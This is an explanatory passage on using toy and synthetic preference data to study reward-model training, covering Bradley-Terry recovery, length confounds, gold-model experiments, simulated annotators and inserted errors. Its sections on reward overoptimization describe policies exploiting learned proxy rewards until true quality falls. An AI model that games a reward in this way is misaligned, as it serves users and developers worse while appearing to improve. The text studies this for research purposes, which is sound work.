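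An experimenter can separate the two sources by training every base model on every dataset. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this design, called cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases in language models. Swapping the datasets shows whether a bias comes from the instruction data, in which case it moves with the data, or from pretraining, in which case it stays with the pretrained model.

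In this invented example, each number is a reward model's score for "love" minus its score for "freedom", divided by the standard deviation of that model's scores so that different scales don't affect the comparison.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Changing the base model shifts the lead of "love" over "freedom" by 1.2, and changing the dataset shifts it by 0.8. Someone who tested only Gemma with dataset A and Llama with dataset B would find a difference of 2.0 but could not tell how much came from the base model and how much from the dataset. Someone who tested only Gemma with dataset A might conclude that the people who labelled the dataset valued love more than freedom, when most of the lead came from Gemma.

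The wording around a short answer can also change the result. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of short items about everyday morality. The models were right on 39% to 89% of the pairs when each item followed a fixed yes/no question, and on 96% to nearly 100% with an instruction that matched the task. In a test of stereotypes, changing the format reversed the direction of one model's score. Christian and colleagues used 54 prompts that vary the wording of one question, so their results do not rule out a similar effect. A stronger comparison of base models would also measure preferences about love and freedom in other ways, for instance by having each reward model choose between two short pieces of advice.

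## What can toy and synthetic preference data show?

Toy preference data can show whether training recovers a known rule, because the experimenter writes the rule and uses it to label the pairs. Human preferences don't come with a known rule, so if a reward model trained on them scores "love" above "freedom", nobody can look up the scores that a perfect model would give. In Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a small teaching example, the hidden rule values correctness and safety more than length, and visitors can watch a linear model learn a weight for each feature.

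Larger experiments replace the rule with a big reward model or a group of prompted language models. These have no simple formula, but they can label any number of pairs and score any output from a trained policy.

### Recovering three hidden values

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word verdict on a film, and the hidden values are 2 for "great", 1 for "good" and 0 for "okay". The Bradley-Terry formula turns these values into preferences:

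| Pair | Difference in value | Chance of preferring the first word |
|---|---|---|
| "great" and "good" | 1 | 0.73 |
| "great" and "okay" | 2 | 0.88 |
| "good" and "okay" | 1 | 0.73 |

Someone who sees only the labels can run the formula backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = log[P/(1 − P)]

A preference of 0.73 gives a difference of about 1, and 0.88 gives about 2. Setting "okay" to 0 therefore recovers the hidden values, though adding any constant to all three would fit the labels equally well.

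The score differences also have to add up. If "great" beat "okay" only 60% of the time while the other two preferences stayed at 73%, no three scores would fit, so the Bradley-Terry model would be wrong for these labels. Labels generated with the formula pass this check, apart from sampling error, so they can't show whether human choices would pass it.

The toy example also shows how much data the method needs. With n labels for one pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is 1/√[nP(1 − P)]. With 100 comparisons of "great" and "good", the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.56 to 1.44, and with 10,000 it is about 0.96 to 1.04. Larger differences are harder to measure because the worse word rarely wins. If the rule has no noise, the better word always wins, so P equals 1 and the estimated difference is infinite. In that case, the labels show the order of the words but not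 the distances between them.

### When the better response is always longer

Now suppose the responses are longer, and the reward model scores each one as

r = a × quality + b × length

with length in tens of words. The hidden rule uses only quality, so a = 1 and b = 0. In every pair, one response is a point better and ten words longer than the other. The difference between their scores is a + b, and the labels show only that this sum is 1. The table shows how often different weights would favour the better response, or the longer one where the two are equally good.

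| Weights on quality and length | Better response is 10 words longer | Same length, one is better | Same quality, one is 10 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (the hidden rule) | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 0 and 1 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 and −2 | 73% | 95% | 12% |

All four sets of weights, even the last, which penalises length, make the same prediction for the training pairs, so more pairs of that kind can't distinguish between them.

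The weights the model learns depend on details unrelated to the labels. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. If the experimenter measures length in single words, the two responses differ by 10 units of length instead of 1. The weight on length then grows ten times as fast as the weight on quality, and length supplies 99% of the difference in score. A neural network may similarly tend to rely on whichever feature its internal state represents most strongly.

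Pairs of equal length let us determine a and b separately, because the two scores in each pair differ by a alone. A preference of 73% in these pairs means that a = 1. Since a + b = 1 in the original pairs, b must be 0.

But if the dataset contains only equal-length pairs, b never affects the loss and keeps its starting value. A linear reward model trained only on one-token responses would therefore neither learn to reward length nor unlearn an existing preference for it.

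This example proves that a shortcut is possible, but not that it is common. In real data, the longer response wins only somewhat more than half the time. Experiments such as those by Singhal and colleagues were needed to show how strongly the scores of real reward models depended on length.

### Adding up the values of words

The experimenter needs a rule for combining the values of individual words into a score for a longer response. Adding them up favours long responses, as it did with token rewards. For example, if "good" is worth 1 and "great" is worth 2, "good, good, good" scores 3 while "great" scores only 2.

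One-word comparisons can't determine how strong this effect is. Adding the same constant to every word's value doesn't change these comparisons, but when the values are summed, the constant becomes a bonus or penalty for every word. The three sets of values below imply exactly the same one-word preferences.

| Response | Sum with values 2, 1, 0 | Sum with values 5, 4, 3 | Sum with values −1, −2, −3 | Average with values 2, 1, 0 |
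|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| "good" three times | 3 | 12 | −6 | 1 |
| "okay" five times | 0 | 15 | −15 | 0 |

With the second set, the longest and worst response scores highest, and with the third, every extra word lowers the score. Averages avoid this because the constant shifts them all equally, so "great" comes first with every set.

Averaging has a different drawback. Adding a good point to a great one lowers the average from 2 to 1.5, even if the reader would like to have both. Yang and colleagues also considered a soft maximum, in which the best tokens count most:

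soft maximum = β log Σ exp(r/β)

Here r is a token's reward, and β sets how strongly the best tokens dominate. They suggest the soft maximum for cases where one key token matters more than several mediocre ones. Replacing β with −β gives a soft minimum, in which the worst tokens count most. If a response has T tokens with the same reward r, the soft maximum is r + β log T and the soft minimum is r − β log T. Length therefore still affects the result, though its effect grows much more slowly than in a sum.

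None of these formulas handles "not great" correctly. If "not" is worth 0, the sum is 2, the same as for "great" alone. One-word comparisons contain no information about how words change each other's meaning, so the experimenter has to assume a rule or collect preferences between longer texts.

In a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues described fine-tuning small Pythia language models on film reviews with a reward based on a table of word values. They took the values from VADER, a list of words whose sentiment ten people had rated. A text's reward was the sum of its words' values, multiplied by five and limited to a fixed range. They trained the models using PPO with a KL penalty. They chose the limit to keep training stable, but it also prevents a long text from receiving unlimited reward.

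The team wanted to see whether a trained model's internal features reflect a reward that the experimenter knows. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and had GPT-4 describe each feature. With the word table, they could then measure how relevant the descriptions were to the reward.

In a related run, a sentiment classifier, rather than the table, supplied the reward. GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features from the fine-tuned model as being about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 from the original model. Marks and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have described general features as if they were about films, because all the sample texts were film reviews.

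Both experiments gave the reward directly to the policy and didn't train a reward model on preference pairs, so they don't show whether preference training would recover the table. An experimenter could test this by using the table to label pairs of texts, training a reward model on the labeled pairs, and comparing the model's scores for single words with the values in the table.

### A large reward model in place of people

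The best-known synthetic experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, asked how far a policy can pursue a learned reward before its answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of labels, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth:

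1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses and always preferred the one to which it gave the higher score.
2. The team used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised policies against each proxy with PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score followed the formula

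gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy; this β is not the KL penalty. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

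Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many pairs raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same pairs four times didn't raise it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data in more detail, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairs and, for each proxy, found the N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold score. The gain at that N grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of pairs.

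They also derived an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. The expected maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. With σ = 1, p = 1 and no limit on K, the ceiling is 3.8 for 600 pairs and 5.2 for 300,000, an increase of only 37% for 500 times as much data.

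The same curve fitted well when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, √(log M) did not fit significantly better than log M. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The curve may therefore reflect the value of more varied prompts as much as the value of more comparisons.

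### How far can a gold model represent people?

Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and that the difference in size imitates this limitation.

Even a large gold model's preferences are not human preferences. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a proxy differs from the gold model, but not what happens when the labels differ from what people want. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because the reward models in their experiment resemble one another. The gold model and all the proxies used the GPT-3 architecture.

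Recent studies still use the same design, with different sources of "truth":

- *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label data for a policy with 410 million parameters.
- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold model that had itself learned from UltraFeedback and 20,000 other preferences from GPT-4, so it stood in for GPT-4 more than for people.
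- *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trained a simulator based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on real human feedback. The simulator scores two responses and picks one at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. Its labels therefore contain noise, but they can't violate that formula's assumptions as human choices might.

The choice of gold model can change many of the labels. Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as their gold model. On examples from RewardBench 2 that ArmoRM had labelled, a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model agreed with it 72% of the time, so using the Skywork model instead would have changed more than a quarter of these labels. A 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM model agreed with ArmoRM 47% of the time.

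In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of short stories from Reddit, with readers' votes as the labels. The gold judge agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges on its labels and used these smaller judges to train policies to write stories. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing a story, while others only named the winner.

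The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But according to the gold judge, the judges that only named the winner produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This agrees with earlier evidence that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts the quality of the trained policy.

It is less clear that people would prefer the same policies. The 79% agreement came from human-written stories, and the policies' stories could be quite different. The gold judge also picks a winner without reasoning, so it may share weaknesses with the judges it favoured. A limited follow-up with another model as the judge was inconclusive.

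### Simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared simulated feedback directly with human feedback. They built 13 simulated annotators by combining different OpenAI models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person.

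The team then trained language models with several methods, using simulated feedback in one set of runs and human feedback in another. The two sets produced nearly the same ranking of systems, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when the team counted only the systems it had trained itself.

The human runs also confirmed the general pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. As the policies scored higher on the learned reward model, people preferred them more at first and then less. The simulated annotators reproduced this pattern, but a single GPT-4 annotator with consistent preferences did not. With its labels, the policies appeared to keep improving with more optimisation, and choosing the best of 1,024 responses appeared to beat PPO easily, although people preferred PPO.

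Dubois and colleagues suspect that noisy labels make the reward model less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. Noise can't be the only cause of exploitation, since the labels in the experiment by Gao and colleagues contained no noise.

A simulation that ranks training methods correctly can still train a poor policy. The table shows how often people preferred each policy to OpenAI's Davinci003 model.

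| Source of preference labels for PPO | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |

The simulation that best reproduced the behaviour of human feedback gave no improvement when people judged the resulting policy. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels gave a better policy but was a misleading guide to how training with human feedback would go. Which simulation to use therefore depends on whether the developer wants to compare methods or train a policy for use.

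Random reversals also imitate only one kind of disagreement. In the toy example, suppose half of the raters have the values 2, 1 and 0 for "great", "good" and "okay", and the other half have 0, 1 and 2. Every comparison then splits evenly, and training would give all three words the same score, although each rater has clear preferences. The labels would look the same as those from raters who had no preference. An experimenter can simulate either case, but finding out which one applies requires data from real people, with several labels from each person.

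### Errors inserted on purpose

Another way to make synthetic data is to damage a good response. The developer then knows which version is worse without anyone comparing them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on Meta's language models, describes using a language model to change objects or attributes and to add calculation mistakes in conversations about images. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), a model edits its own correct solutions to mathematics problems by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens.

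A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the errors, as it can with Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs. Reward models trained on inserted errors often generalise poorly for this reason.

*World Models in Words* (2026) compared inserted and natural errors using a vision-language model trained on inserted mistakes in physical reasoning. The model preferred the valid answer in 79% of pairs with new kinds of inserted error, and in 71% of pairs where the mistake came from the original model. Training on inserted errors therefore partly transferred to real ones. The natural errors were also more ambiguous and often involved several steps, so the eight-point drop may partly reflect harder questions.

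Making the inserted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication solutions in which a language model had made a mistake, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point of each mistake. The artificial errors included nearly all of the real ones, but training on such errors failed to teach the models to correct their own mistakes. The experiment shows that a synthetic dataset can contain the right errors without teaching the intended skill, though it did not involve reward models.

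When a question has a known answer, developers can create preference pairs without editing responses. They have a model answer the question many times, check each answer, and pair a correct response with an incorrect one. Both responses then come from the same model, and the mistakes are ones it really makes. Correct and incorrect responses can still differ in length, so developers would have to balance length separately.

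### From synthetic data to real preferences

Some experiments use real responses but change the labels in a known way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH data after randomly swapping a chosen share of the labels. When half are swapped, the labels contain no information about which response is better or whether longer responses are better. The rewards still had a correlation of 0.39 with length, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. (The two figures use different measures of correlation, so the size of the increase is approximate.) The length effect with half the labels swapped can't come from a preference in the labels. It more likely comes from the base model or the training process, and one-word toy responses could not have revealed it.

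Synthetic data can also build on real pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 human preferences and made small random changes to a language model's internal representation of each response, keeping the original labels. Reward models trained on the expanded data did better than those trained on pairs with newly written text.

The team proved that the better response usually stays better if the changes are small compared with the original difference in quality. If that difference is 2 and the changes can shift it by at most 0.5, the new difference is at least 1.5. If the original difference is 0.3, the order can reverse. The team measured quality with the best reward function for the original preferences, so if those preferences favour long answers, the synthetic ones will too.

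Results from toy or synthetic data are more likely to hold for real preferences under these conditions:

- **The features occur together as often as in real data.** An experiment on length bias should match how often the longer response wins in real pairs, and by how much the lengths differ.
- **The source of the labels is independent of the model being tested.** A gold model from the same family may share the proxy's mistakes and hide them.
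- **The labels contain realistic disagreement.** This includes lasting differences between people as well as random errors.
- **The responses resemble those the policy will write.** Agreement on human-written text or on inserted errors is weaker evidence.
- **The conclusion is about which method works better.** In AlpacaFarm, the ranking of methods carried over to people, while the gains from simulated training did not.

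Even when these conditions seem to hold, the developer should test the result with people. *PanicToCalm* (2025), on a counselling chatbot for panic attacks, compared GPT-4o's simulated preferences with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-4o matched the majority on 88% of 50 pairs, although the experts agreed only moderately with one another. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested a trained policy, a Llama model that had learned to write product descriptions from a simulated audience's reactions. People chose its descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

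A small test can easily miss an improvement of that size. A developer needs about 540 human comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference rate of 56%, while 50 comparisons would rarely distinguish it from an even split.
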